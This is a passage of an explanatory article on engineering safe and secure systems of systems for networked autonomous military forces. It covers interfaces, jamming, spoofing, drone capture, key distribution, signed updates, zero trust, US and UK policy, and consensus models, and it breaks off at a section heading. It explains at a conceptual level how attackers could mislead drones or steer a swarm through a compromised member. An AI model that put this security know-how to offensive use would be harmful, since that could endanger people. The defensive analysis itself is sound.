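# Safe and secure systems of systems for networked autonomous forces

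## What systems of systems and autonomous forces are

A system of systems is a set of independently useful, separately managed systems that people link to do what none of them can do alone. Examples include the Internet and a national air traffic control network. Engineers call the members constituent systems. In an armed force, these are drones, radars, missile batteries, ships and command posts, linked mostly by the messages they exchange. A networked autonomous force is a military system of systems in which some members are machines that sense and act with limited human control.

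Armed forces have run systems of systems for decades, chiefly for air defence. Autonomous ones are now getting their own institutions. In September 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the country's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for firming up the proposal (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The engineering guidance is much older. The US Department of Defense's *Systems Engineering Guide for Systems of Systems* dates from 2008. George Mason University's *Update to the Department of Defense Systems Engineering Guide*, which describes a revision that began in 2025, calls the 2008 guide largely out of step with the technical literature.

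### Maier's characteristics

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998), which proposed two tests. The first is operational independence, which means that each constituent system could still do useful work for its own operators if the whole were taken apart. The second is managerial independence, which means that the constituent systems actually run for their own purposes and their owners buy and maintain them separately. Later writers usually credit Maier with five characteristics, adding evolutionary development (the whole is never finished, because constituents join, leave and change on their own schedules), emergent behaviour (the whole does things that no constituent does) and geographic distribution (the constituents are far enough apart that they exchange little but information).

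Engineers disagree about how much the three added characteristics matter. SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an entry in an online reference work for systems engineers, treats only the two kinds of independence as decisive. Cavalcante, Batista and Oquendo (2024), in *Looking back and forward*, require all five characteristics. Maier rejected distance as a test because a complete air defence system can fit on one warship.

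The dispute over distance hardly matters for drones, but independence does. If one office buys a hundred identical drones, one unit flies them, and a single drone can do nothing useful, Maier's tests count them as one system with a hundred parts, just as a missile is one system however complex it is inside. If the drones are then connected to another service's radar and a third organisation's command software, each with its own work to do, the result is a system of systems, and nobody has full control over what its members will be like next year.

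### Four types, by who holds authority

Maier classified systems of systems as directed, collaborative or virtual. In 2008, US defence engineers added a fourth type, acknowledged, which they had found in their own programmes.

In a directed system of systems, one authority builds and runs the whole for a set purpose, and the members normally operate under its control. Maier's example is integrated air defence, where radars, missile batteries and fighters operate under a single command. The system is designed so that its members can also work alone, even a single gunner with binoculars.

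An acknowledged system of systems has a recognised goal, a manager and a budget, but its member systems keep their own owners, funding and plans, so the manager has to negotiate changes. In the US Ballistic Missile Defense System, for example, the Missile Defense Agency manages the whole but depends on ships and radars that the armed services operate and also need for other work.

In a collaborative system of systems, nobody can compel anyone else. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Federated Mission Networking* describes a fair military example, in which nations connect their own networks for an operation on the basis of "trust, willingness and commitment". The example fits only loosely, because NATO's Military Committee sets the rules for those who join.

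A virtual system of systems has no central authority or agreed purpose, but it still produces large-scale behaviour. The usual military example is the Global Information Grid, the US defence department's name in the 2000s for its worldwide networks and information services.

Most real systems of systems mix these types and shift between them over time, according to SEBoK. The distinction still matters. Maier warned that builders who mistake a collaborative system for a directed one will rely on cooperation across administrative boundaries that they cannot count on, and he gave a battle management system spanning several armed services as a likely example. The mistake can also weaken security, because a directed force can order every member to install a software fix, whereas a collaborative one can only ask. Members that decline either stay on the network without the fix or leave a gap by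 their absence.

### A small force and its links

Maier argued that when the members of a system of systems are independent, the architect can design only the interfaces between them. He also cited an older engineering maxim that "the greatest dangers are also at the interfaces."

In a force of four, for example, a sensor drone finds a target, command software works out a plan, a human commander approves or refuses it, and an armed ground vehicle acts. The drone, the software and the vehicle might each come from a different firm.

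| Link | What passes over it |
|---|---|
| Navigation satellites to drone and vehicle | Timed radio signals, from which each computes its position and sets its clock |
| Drone to command software | Images, the target's position, the time of the sighting, a label such as "truck" with a confidence score, and the drone's own position and battery level |
| Command software to drone | Areas to search and requests to look again |
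| Command software to commander | The proposed target, the evidence for it, the proposed route and weapon, and the time left to decide |
| Commander to command software | Approval or refusal, with limits of place and time |
| Command software to vehicle | The target's position, the route, the permission to fire and the moment it expires |
| Vehicle to command software | Position, fuel, ammunition, faults and the result of the action |

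Kopetz (2013), in *System-of-Systems Complexity*, asks designers to specify three things for every such interface: the form of the messages, their meaning and their timing. Form is the easiest to get right. Meaning is misinterpreted if the drone reports height above sea level and the vehicle's software reads it as height above the ground, even though both conventions are sensible and each firm's own tests pass. Timing matters because a report that arrives four minutes late can misplace a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour by more than three kilometres.

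The commander also needs time to check what is being approved over the link. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a September 2026 hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may produce results faster than people can authenticate them. If they are right, an approval message can arrive intact without the check it is supposed to represent.

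The small force's drone may also be finding targets for an artillery unit with different priorities. In *A Systems Thinking Approach to Engineering Challenges of Military Systems-of-Systems*, written for Australia's defence science agency, Chen and Unewisse (2016) argue that forces usually face many interdependent systems of systems at once, and that the collection becomes chaotic when nobody specifies which systems depend on which others.

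### Degrees of autonomy and kinds of group

Autonomy is a machine's ability to sense and act with some independence from human control, and it varies by degree. An armed vehicle might need a person at the controls throughout, follow a route that a person has drawn, choose its own route to a given place, or search an area and pick its own targets. The degree can also differ between functions, so a vehicle might drive itself entirely but leave every decision to fire to the commander. Asking whether a weapon "is autonomous" can therefore cause confusion. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) finds no agreement on what the term means, even as the Pentagon pushes to put AI in weapons.

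In systems engineering, *Basic Concepts on Systems of Systems* (Ceccarelli, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2016) defines an autonomous system as one that can provide its services without guidance by another system, and gives the example of a car together with its driver. By that definition, a fully crewed frigate is autonomous. To avoid confusion, it is better to call that property independence and keep "autonomy" for what the machine does without a person.

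Groups of autonomous machines differ in how they arrive at joint action. Usage is not settled, but four words are worth keeping apart.

A coordinated group follows a plan that fits its members' actions together in advance. Two drones search neighbouring strips at different heights and need never exchange a message. In a collaborative group the members share what they learn and divide the work among themselves as they go, so that if one drone runs low on battery another takes over its strip. (The word describes behaviour in this case. A collaborative group of drones can belong to a directed system of systems.)

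Each machine in a swarm follows simple rules for reacting to its near neighbours, and no member holds the plan. Common rules are to steer away from any neighbour that comes too close, match the neighbours' speed and heading, and stay near the middle of those in view. Cavalcante and colleagues describe drones from several city councils that fly to a flood zone as one flock, split into smaller flocks to watch different areas, and then rejoin. Each drone responds only to its neighbours, and the flock can form even without radio contact between the drones.

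A teamed group combines people and machines, or crewed and uncrewed vehicles, in different roles under human leadership. The force of four is a teamed group. A force can be of several kinds at once, such as a pilot teamed with a swarm.

### Emergence, and why testing the parts is not enough

The flock is an example of emergence. An emergent property belongs to the whole, cannot be found in any member, and disappears when the whole is broken up. Kopetz classifies these properties as expected or unforeseen, and as beneficial or detrimental. Cavalcante and colleagues instead define emergent behaviour as unexpected, so an engineer who designs for it must expect unexpected behaviour, which they admit is an oxymoron. Kopetz's scheme is more useful for a force because designers want the flock and plan for it. They fear properties that are both unforeseen and detrimental. An emergent risk is a danger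 of this kind that arises from interactions among components and is absent from each component alone.

Kopetz's own example is deadlock, which can occur in the small force. Suppose the drone must hold its place as a radio relay until the vehicle reports arrival, and the vehicle must not enter the last kilometre without a fresh image of the target. If the drone has to move to take that image, each machine waits for the other, in range of the enemy, until a battery runs out. This can happen even though both rules are prudent and both machines pass every test their makers set.

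Testing the whole force would catch that deadlock if somebody tried the right combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the force. A force of *n* members has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, which makes 6 for four members and 780 for forty. If each member has ten modes of operation, four members have 10,000 joint states and forty have 10⁴⁰. No test programme can cover that many, and an enemy can look for the untested ones.

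Testing a system of systems also faces organisational obstacles. According to SEBoK, often nobody has the money or authority to test the whole, its members change on different schedules, and a full test after every change would cost too much. Honour (2013), in *Verification and Validation Issues in Systems of Systems*, adds that verification needs firm requirements to check against, and the owners of a system of systems rarely agree on any. The US Army's Future Combat Systems tried to impose requirements from the top. Over six years of work, its planned first deployment slipped by seven years, and the Department of Defense cancelled the programme.

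Honour instead proposes to keep evaluating the whole system of systems during exercises and real operations, which is often the only way to discover emergent behaviour. This is difficult for an armed force because some situations are too dangerous to stage, and simulations can replace them only to the extent that the interactions are modelled correctly.

### Safety, security and the basic threats

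Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, whatever the cause, while security is protection against deliberate attack. The deadlocked drone and vehicle are a safety problem that involves no attacker, and the theft of a list of radio frequencies is a security breach that may never hurt anyone. In a networked force, though, one kind of problem can turn into the other within seconds.

Suppose an enemy transmits false satellite-navigation signals to the sensor drone. The drone calculates the target's position by adding its own position *p*, which it gets from the satellites, to the target's distance and direction *r*, which it measures with its camera and rangefinder. The false signals shift *p* by an error *e*, so the drone reports the target at *p* + *e* + *r*. If *e* is 400 metres to the east, the command software plans a strike 400 metres east of the enemy. The commander sees a genuine picture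 of the real target and approves the strike. The vehicle then drives to its firing point, aims accurately at the wrong position and hits whoever is there.

No part has broken. The drone did not crash and the vehicle did not fire without permission, which is roughly what safety means for each machine on its own. Ceccarelli and colleagues class safety as an emergent property, meaning that safety for the whole differs from safety for a member. The remedy also involves how the members interact. The vehicle might have stopped if it had compared the reported position with what its own camera could see, but somebody had to design that check into the force.

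Discussions of such forces commonly cover four threats. Jamming floods a radio channel with noise to block genuine signals. Spoofing sends a receiver counterfeit signals that it accepts as genuine, as with the misled drone. Capture gives the enemy a vehicle, its software, its stored data and perhaps its cryptographic keys. A compromised member is a constituent system that an adversary controls or feeds false data while the other systems still trust it.

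A compromised member is the threat most specific to systems of systems, because it exploits the cooperation that makes them useful. Maier identified this problem in the Internet of 1998, whose distributed control relied on a "good intentions" model and was vulnerable to any node that misbehaved, by accident or on purpose. Algorithms that could withstand bad intentions already existed, but network designers had not adopted them.

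### The kinds of evidence

*A Review on Integrating Autonomy Into System of Systems* (Torkjazi and Raz, 2024) surveys research on adding machines that use AI to a system of systems. It reports gaps in the available methods under four headings, one of which is test and evaluation and another emergence, safety and performance. The existing evidence is of several kinds. Design documents record what architects intend. Mathematical models trace how a fault or an attack could spread from member to member, while simulations, robot experiments and wargames show how members interact under chosen conditions. Hazard analyses look for dangers in a design before anyone builds it. One such method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), looks for unsafe commands as well as broken parts. Formal proofs establish that a design follows a stated rule under stated assumptions, and in attack tests specialists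 try to break in. Accident reports and security audits cover equipment that forces have built and used.

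## How security requirements shape the architecture: design documents

*Systems Engineering of Autonomy* (Woudenberg, 2020) describes a model of autonomy, developed by engineers at Lockheed Martin, in which security is a separate layer. The engineers began with the narrower question of how to describe teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and found that ten US government organisations defined autonomy differently and kept changing their definitions.

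### Three layers and five kinds of trust

The entity layer is the single vehicle or weapon, with its own sensors and software. The integrated-system layer is the chain from detecting a target through planning to firing. The system-security layer concerns the integrity of everything in the other two.

Woudenberg wants designers to look beyond the vehicle, and uses a stop sign to show why. A self-driving car that has to recognise the sign with a camera needs difficult software. If the sign announces itself by radio, the car's task becomes much easier. Woudenberg presents this as a gain, which it is, but the example also shows why a third layer is necessary. Once cars obey radio announcements, anybody who can imitate a stop sign can stop the traffic. Researchers have done something similar to real cars. As the Technology Innovation Institute's *A Zero Trust approach to autonomous systems of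 systems security* recounts, they imitated the unprotected radio messages of tyre-pressure sensors and made a car report a flat tyre when the tyre was sound. (The institute is a research body in Abu Dhabi, and its paper is mainly about drone swarms.)

Woudenberg includes the security layer because new connections create new ways in. Weapons that work together, networked sensors, remotely run targeting chains and new links to legacy equipment all add to the attack surface, the points where an adversary could enter or influence a system. A radar from the 1990s may have sent its picture only to a screen in its own cabin, so its designers had no reason to make it verify requests for data. If a drone force connects to that radar, the missing check exposes the whole force. The layer also includes defences that autonomy makes possible, such as software that monitors a network in real time and reacts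 to an intrusion.

The second half of the article adds a trust framework based on questions from five groups. Developers ask whether the system does what they designed it to do, and buyers ask whether it does what they requested. Users ask whether it will behave as they expect. Cybersecurity specialists ask what risks autonomy itself creates, and regulators ask whether the system will become a "menace". Designers should collect the answers early and use them, along with the expected terrain, weather, threats and communications, to limit what the force may do before anyone chooses its technology.

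The groups will sometimes disagree. A regulator may approve of a drone that lands as soon as it loses contact, because it cannot fly into an airliner's path, but a security specialist may worry that it could land beside the enemy. Woudenberg's framework reveals such conflicts but has no rule for settling them.

### Jamming, interception and the lost link

A jammer stops messages, so one defence is to need fewer of them. Suppose a drone streams video at 2 megabits per second to a command post, where software looks for trucks. If the drone runs that software itself, it can send a 200-byte report whenever it finds a truck. One second of video uses as much of the channel as 1,250 of these reports. A short report is more likely to get through a gap in the jamming, and it gives an eavesdropper less to study. But the recognition software is then on board a drone that the enemy might shoot down and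 take apart.

Onboard decisions also have to cover the case in which no message arrives. The Technology Innovation Institute lists a lost link among the threats to a drone, along with jamming and stolen keys. Lost-link behaviour is what an autonomous vehicle is programmed to do when communication fails. Each simple option helps in some circumstances, but an enemy who knows which one the vehicle uses can exploit it.

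| Lost-link behaviour | Why a designer might choose it | What an enemy could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the launch point | Recovers the drone | Jam the drone to send it away, then follow it home |
| Circle and wait | Keeps the drone near its task | Shoot at a predictable target, or wait for its battery to run out |
| Land at once | Keeps the drone clear of other aircraft | Collect it |
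| Carry on with the mission | Denies the jammer any effect | Exploit the fact that nobody can now call the drone off |

Designers can combine these rules. A drone might carry on for thirty seconds in case the interruption is brief, climb to look for a signal, and then leave by a route that does not lead straight home. Designers can also set separate rules for movement and firing. In the force of four, the vehicle's permission to fire has an expiry time. Jamming can therefore delay a strike, but if it stops the commander from cancelling an approval after seeing civilians near the target, the approval still expires. A jammer that blocks the command link may also block satellite navigation, in which case the drone must find its way back by camera or by measuring its own motion.

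A rule that is sensible for one vehicle can cause trouble across a force. If forty drones follow the same rule and lose the same relay at once, they will all head for the same landing strip. Drone boats have already had a similar problem, idling together. Designers can vary the delays and routes, but only if at least one designer has considered all forty drones as a group.

Mesh networks make the link fail less often because each drone relays messages for the others, so traffic can take another route when one path fails. Suppose each radio hop works nine times in ten. A message that needs three hops then gets through 73 per cent of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). If it can also travel by a second, separate three-hop route, at least one copy arrives 93 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that the routes fail independently, but a jammer beside the command post would block both routes.

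The Technology Innovation Institute proposes a hierarchical mesh that reconfigures itself after an attack. More capable "fog drones" sit between the cloud and simpler "edge drones" and summarise what the edge drones report. This greatly reduces radio traffic, but it also makes the fog drones better targets, because an attacker who controls one can falsify the reports of every drone beneath it. End-to-end encryption would stop a relay from reading or altering a message, but a fog drone has to read the reports to summarise them.

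Interception is a separate problem from jamming. Armed forces have encrypted drone traffic for years. *DoW Issuances*, a list of instructions from the Department of War (until recently the Department of Defense), includes a secret one from 2011 on encrypting airborne imagery and drone control signals. Encryption hides what a message contains, but an enemy direction-finder can still detect the transmission. A drone on a dangerous mission may therefore keep radio silence except at set times or after finding something. Some drones in Ukraine avoid the problem by communicating through a trailing optical fibre instead of by radio.

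Radio silence conflicts with another defence, regular contact with a control centre. The Technology Innovation Institute suggests that such contact could reveal which drones an attacker has compromised, so that the rest can route their messages around them. The control centre can't check a drone that stays silent, so the designer has to decide whether being found or being impersonated is the greater danger on a given mission.

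### Capture, keys and expendable drones

A captured drone may contain cryptographic keys, the secret numbers that machines use to encrypt messages and prove their identity. How much the enemy gains depends on how the force distributed the keys.

The easiest arrangement for 50 drones is to give them all the same key. Any drone can then communicate with any other, and a technician can load the key in minutes. But anyone who extracts the key from one wrecked drone can read all the traffic and pose as any member of the force.

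At the other extreme, every pair of drones has its own key. A force of 50 then needs 50 × 49 / 2, or 1,225, keys, and each drone stores 49 of them. Capturing one drone exposes only those 49, and the remaining 1,176 stay secret. However, the keys become harder to manage as the force grows. Adding a fifty-first drone requires 50 new keys, and a different one must be delivered to each existing drone. A force of 500 needs 124,750 keys in total.

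Public-key cryptography avoids most of this work. Each drone holds one private key that it never sends, and an authority signs a certificate that ties the matching public key to that drone's identity. Two drones that have had no earlier contact can check each other's certificates and agree on a new key for their session.

| Arrangement for 50 drones | Keys to distribute | Secrets stored on each drone | What one captured drone gives away |
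|---|---|---|---|
| One shared key | 1 | 1 | All traffic, and the power to pose as any drone |
| A key for every pair | 1,225 | 49 | Its own conversations, and the power to pose as that drone |
| Certificates | 50 private keys, plus the authority's signing key | 1 | The power to pose as that drone until the others learn that the authority has revoked its certificate |

Revocation means telling the rest of the force to stop accepting a certificate. Somebody first has to notice that the drone has been captured, which is hard to tell apart from a crash or radio silence. The revocation message then has to reach every member, including those the enemy is jamming. Certificates that expire after, for example, six hours limit the damage without any message, but they also lock out a friendly drone that has been out of contact for seven hours. The power to revoke is also worth stealing, since an attacker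 who could forge revocations could make the members of a force reject one another.

Someone who captures a drone can find more than its keys. The Technology Innovation Institute's threat list includes dismantled drones and physical access to ports and chips. The Department of War's *Zero Trust for Operational Technology*, guidance for machinery such as power grids and water plants, warns that its cybersecurity controls may not be enough once an adversary has physical access. The department's remedy for such machinery is fences, locks and patrols, none of which protect a drone over enemy territory.

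It is safer to assume that the enemy will eventually read everything on an expendable drone. The drone should therefore carry the day's search area but not the rest of the plan, keys only for its own mission, and no map of friendly positions. This conflicts with the defence against jamming, because a drone that decides more for itself needs more software and more knowledge of the mission. A force can reduce the conflict by giving the demanding work to a few machines that stay farther back.

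### Tampered software

An attacker who can change a drone's software does not need to capture the drone. In one of the Technology Innovation Institute's test scenarios, a swarm receives new software by radio and an attacker tries to introduce a corrupted version.

Signed updates are the first defence. The maker computes a short fingerprint of the new software and signs the fingerprint with a private key. The drone computes its own fingerprint of the software and uses the maker's public key to check the signature. If a single bit of the software has changed, the check fails and the drone rejects the update. The drone should also reject a correctly signed version older than its own, or an attacker could reinstall a version with a known flaw.

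A signature shows who approved the software but doesn't show that the software is safe. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders planted malicious code at the supplier, and thousands of customers installed it in a properly signed update. Signing also concentrates risk, because a mistake in an approved update reaches the whole fleet.

Attestation extends the check to other people's machines. To find out what software the sensor drone is running, the artillery unit sends it a random number. A protected chip on the drone measures the installed software, signs the measurement together with the random number, and returns both. The artillery's software compares the measurement with a list of approved versions, and the random number proves that the reply is not a recording of an earlier one. The method depends on an accurate list. If five makers each release monthly updates, somebody has to send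 every new measurement to every member that might run the check, or drones with legitimate software will start to fail it.

The Technology Innovation Institute wants to apply the same distrust inside each drone. Today, a flight controller accepts the separate chips for motors and sensors if they start up as expected. The institute proposes that the main processor authenticate each chip cryptographically before connecting to it. This would help against a supplier that substitutes parts, but it would not detect a malicious circuit inserted into a genuine chip during manufacture. For that case, the institute suggests locking part of the chip's design with a secret key that the factory never receives, so that a saboteur cannot fully understand the design.

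Isolation limits the damage when these checks fail. The designer divides the software into compartments, so that a flaw in the program that handles video does not give an intruder control of the motors. The institute's example is general-purpose drone-control software with a video-streaming feature that a particular mission never uses. Nobody tests the feature much, but an attacker can still reach it. Removing it is best, and isolating it from everything important is next best. Engineers have mathematically proved some isolation software correct. However, isolation can slow a machine down, because the compartments have to check and encrypt what they send each other. The institute notes that the processors it favours lack hardware to speed this up.

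### Many owners and levels of secrecy

These measures are simplest to apply when one organisation owns every machine. In a system of systems, the drone, the command software and the artillery have different owners, and no owner can inspect the others' equipment at will. Older networks used a strong perimeter to block outsiders and trusted everything inside it, which does not protect against a compromised member that is already inside.

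Zero trust is the design rule that a system must check every request, wherever it comes from, on the assumption that a breach has already happened. The research firm Forrester introduced the term in 2010 for office networks. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, has since written guidelines for implementing zero trust in military and other national security systems. Its *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* traces these guidelines to a civilian standard from 2020.

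Suppose the artillery unit's software sends the small force a request for the position of a truck that the sensor drone has found. A zero-trust check might run as follows.

1. The artillery's software signs its request and attaches its certificate, the time and a number it has never used before. A gatekeeper program in front of the target data receives the request.
2. The gatekeeper checks the signature, confirms that nobody has revoked the certificate, and looks at the number to make sure that this is not a recording of an earlier request.
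3. It asks for attestation and learns that the artillery's computer is running approved software.
4. It consults the policy. This unit may receive target positions inside its own sector, during this operation, up to a given level of secrecy.
5. It releases the truck's position and the time of the sighting, encrypted for that unit alone. It holds back the video and the drone's own location, which the artillery does not need.
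6. It records the exchange. The next request goes through the same steps, and an unusual pattern, such as a demand for every target in the country, leads to a refusal and an alarm.

An intruder who has taken over the artillery's computer may pass the second step, since the stolen certificate is genuine. The main benefit of the design is that the third step may still catch the intruder, and if it does not, the fourth and fifth limit what the intruder can learn.

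The same check does not detect that false satellite signals have thrown off the sensor drone's reported position by 400 metres. The drone has a valid certificate and approved software, and its report is within policy, so the gatekeeper would securely deliver the wrong position to the right recipient. Authentication establishes where a message came from, but the force still needs the vehicle's camera check to learn whether the message is true.

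Networks with different classification levels need a stricter barrier between them, a guarded gateway that US policy calls a cross-domain solution. Suppose a cheap, unclassified drone needs a radar track held on a secret network. The gateway takes the track apart, keeps the fields its rules permit, perhaps rounds the position to hide how accurate the radar is, and builds a new message for the drone's network. It inspects traffic in the opposite direction differently, because the concern there is malicious code. According to the department's list, its instruction on these gateways dates from 2015 and was last changed in 2017, so it predates the drone forces that now need the gateways.

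One security argument for open interfaces, which are published rules for how components connect, is that gateways and gatekeepers need predictable message formats. Open interfaces also let a force replace a supplier whose product turns out to be unsafe. Attackers can read the published rules too, so protection has to come from keys and checks rather than an obscure format. Open interfaces make it easier for many firms to join, so the owner has more suppliers to examine. The US Army, for example, screens vendors for Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), its programme for a shared battlefield data and command network.

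### The rules in force

In the defence act for fiscal year 2022, the US Congress required the Pentagon's chief information officer and the head of US Cyber Command to develop a zero-trust strategy that covered weapon systems as well as ordinary networks (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2025). In July 2025, a departmental memorandum, DTM 25-003, required every part of the department to reach a minimum standard called Target Level on all classified and unclassified systems, including control systems.

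*Zero Trust for Operational Technology* applies to the electrical supply that feeds a weapon system but excludes the weapon's internal targeting and firing systems, for which the department promises separate guidance. The document lists 105 activities for the machinery it covers, 84 of them in the minimum. Perez notes in *DOD Issues Zero Trust OT Guidance* that there is no deadline. A timetable in Resnick's slides, *Zero Trust Sprint Update* (2025), gives fiscal year 2027 for information technology, a notional fiscal year 2030 for operational technology, and no year for weapons.

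Randy Resnick, a senior official in the zero-trust office, has doubted that every weapon needs zero trust. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, quoted him asking how to put elements of it into weapon systems "and whether or not it even makes sense". His doubt is reasonable, because continuous authentication is far more useful on a drone that takes requests from several services for twelve hours than on a missile that flies for ninety seconds and receives one message.

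It is unclear whether the 2025 memorandum is still in force. The Department of War's *Directive-Type Memorandums*, a list from May 2026, gave it an expiry date of 17 July 2026. As of September, none of the permanent instructions the department lists for information technology and cybersecurity is on zero trust. The department may have extended the memorandum, as it often does with others. For example, one from 2013 was still on the May list. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon plans to publish zero trust strategy 2.0 in early 2026* (2025) reported that officials hoped to release a revised strategy around March 2026.

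Official attention has since moved towards weapons. When US agencies issued a joint guide for operational technology in April 2026, the Department of War's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, spoke of fortifying "interconnected weapon systems". In December, *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* (Bernstein, 2026) reported that defence leaders were working to secure old hardware. As far as public documents show, though, engineers designing a US combat drone have a general instruction to adopt zero trust but no weapon-specific list of requirements for meeting it.

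Britain has approached the matter through a directive on AI, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, which is addressed to the ministry and the armed forces. A ministry summary of its work on responsible AI calls the directive its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely. The directive applies to robotic and autonomous systems as well as office software, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Implementing dependable AI in defence*. AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, an entry in a database of AI rules, lists five principles that the ministry's AI must follow: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, the mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. The directive also covers safety, security and assurance (showing with evidence that a system meets its requirements).

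Engineers still have to decide how to apply such principles. A requirement for "reliability", for example, does not specify how long a drone should wait before it treats a link as lost. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the directive's requirements and the practical difficulties of implementing them. The British directive covers AI wherever it runs, while the American zero-trust rules cover access to systems, whether or not they contain AI. A networked autonomous force needs both, and the worst problems may arise where they meet, such as when a well-tested AI acts on a properly authenticated but false report.

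### The case for cheap mass

All of this protection takes money and time, and a commander might do better to spend both on more drones. Suppose a million dollars buys either 500 plain drones at $2,000 each or 100 hardened ones at $10,000 each. If jamming and other attacks stop 70 per cent of the plain drones but only 20 per cent of the hardened ones, 150 plain drones reach their targets, compared with 80 hardened ones. The plain fleet would still get more drones to their targets than those 80 as long as more than 16 per cent of it got through.

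Speed strengthens the argument. An enemy changes its jamming from month to month, and a maker that can fit a new radio in two weeks may be safer in practice than one that spends a year having a better radio certified. Cheap drones can also do serious damage. The Technology Innovation Institute recalls that about half a dozen of them slowed Saudi oil production for days. (The example shows what an attacker can do to a fixed target. It does not compare plain drones with hardened ones.)

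The arithmetic assumes that each drone is lost independently, but if all 500 share one key or one software flaw, an enemy who finds it can stop them all at once. If there is a 30 per cent chance of this, the expected number of arrivals falls from 150 to 105, which is still more than 80. But no drones arrive in three operations out of ten, and a commander whose troops are relying on them may prefer the smaller, steadier number.

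Large numbers of cheap drones also work much better against some threats than others. They can make up for drones that the enemy jams or shoots down, because each loss costs $2,000 and has no further effect. But a compromised drone continues to do harm. It can report false targets to the artillery, and the 499 uncompromised drones help only if somebody compares the drones' reports.

A force could sensibly save money by leaving out jam-resistant antennas and tamper-proof cases, which add cost to every airframe, and accepting heavy losses. It could still keep signature checks, which are mostly software and cost little to copy, and a separate identity for each drone, which takes some labour when the force loads the keys. It could also buy from several makers so that one flaw does not ground every drone, though it would then have more interfaces to get right.

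### What security costs

Delay is the drawback that critics mention most often, and its length depends on whether software or a person checks the message. Six automatic checks of 50 milliseconds each take 0.3 seconds, in which a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves about four metres. A five-minute review by a person at a gateway takes a thousand times as long. Cryptography is seldom the slow part, so designers can save more time by agreeing release rules in advance than by weakening the encryption.

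A system that refuses requests can also be dangerous. Defense-Aerospace's *Air Force Establishes Zero Trust Portfolio Management Office to Meet 2027 Cybersecurity* describes a US Air Force plan in which routers block anything that does not match policy, without waiting for a person, and a component that fails must shut down or isolate itself. These rules suit a payroll network, but a drone that shuts down in flight crashes. A drone that isolates itself loses its link, so an expired certificate could have the same effect as enemy jamming.

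The Department of War warns in its guidance for operational technology that standard office security can be "ineffective and potentially dangerous". Operators of such machinery often put availability and safety ahead of secrecy. Some of their computers depend on particular old versions of an operating system, and a routine security update may break them. A drone should probably apply different rules to different functions. Without a valid check, it should refuse to fire or accept a new mission, but keep flying and avoiding collisions.

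Usability matters because people bypass security that gets in their way. A soldier who has to log in again under fire, wearing gloves, will leave the session open or share an account with the rest of the crew. The gatekeeper will then record six users as one. The design principles that the Technology Innovation Institute reproduces include keeping security mechanisms easy to use. This is good advice, but it is hard to follow when one operator supervises forty drones.

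Security requirements reduce interoperability most in coalitions. An ally's drone may carry a certificate from an authority that the others do not recognise, or lack a chip capable of attestation. The force can exclude the drone and lose its reports, or connect it through a gateway that accepts its reports but sends very little back. The gateway lets the ally contribute, but the ally may feel that it is not being treated as a full partner.

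### Intentions and results

Design documents are good evidence of what engineers considered but weak evidence that a design works. Woudenberg supports the Lockheed Martin frameworks by noting that the US Air Force's chief scientist had independently developed similar ones. The agreement suggests that both teams saw the same problem, but both could have missed the same weaknesses, and neither comparison involved an attack. The Technology Innovation Institute describes hijackings, jamming and corrupt updates as scenarios for its testbeds, but it mostly writes about defeating them in the future tense.

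A system can depart far from its design. Cloud One, the US Air Force's cloud-computing platform, has a zero-trust architecture, but *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust* (Bernstein, 2026) reports that intruders got in and that contractors discovered the breach while patching a vulnerability. According to one source, the intruders exploited a software flaw to reach the control plane, which administrators use to manage the rest of the platform. The department has not officially confirmed the attack.

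John Kindervag, who devised the zero-trust model, told Bernstein that when a system described as zero trust fails, the cause is "a policy failure in some part of the process". He was not referring to Cloud One in particular. He may be right, but if every breach is blamed on applying zero trust improperly, breaches can never be evidence against the model. A buyer who reads the architecture document also still cannot tell a sound installation from a faulty one.

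## Mathematical models of how faults and attacks spread

A mathematical model lets engineers work out the consequences of a design before anyone builds it. Models of networked forces mostly treat vehicles, sensors and command posts as nodes, with a link wherever one node receives information from another or depends on it. The results are exact, but they hold only for forces that meet the model's assumptions, some of which are hard to meet in a war.

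### Agreement by averaging

Suppose five vehicles must agree on how many minutes from now to set off, and none of them is in charge. Each can repeatedly replace its own number with an average of that number and its neighbours' numbers. In symbols, vehicle *i* updates its value *x*ᵢ by the rule

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*)

where the sum covers the vehicle itself and its neighbours, and the weights *w* are positive and add up to one. Engineers call this linear consensus. The same arithmetic can merge sensor readings or align the headings of a flock. If every vehicle follows the rule and at least one vehicle's value can reach all the others, directly or through neighbours, the numbers converge.

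Now suppose four honest vehicles start at 10, 12, 14 and 16, and a fifth, controlled by an enemy, always reports 100. All five hear one another and use equal weights. After one step each honest vehicle holds (10 + 12 + 14 + 16 + 100)/5 = 30.4. Each later step closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 100, so the honest vehicles reach 44.3 after two steps, 90.7 after ten and 99.0 after twenty. (The honest average starts at 13, so the gap after *t* steps is 87 × 0.8ᵗ.) Although the honest vehicles follow their instructions exactly, they converge on the enemy's value, which is far from any of their starting values.

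*Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier proofs that a single node can steer a whole group to its own value by holding that value constant. A legitimate leader can steer a flock in the same way, so the averaging rule does not distinguish a commander from a compromised member.

### Discarding the extremes

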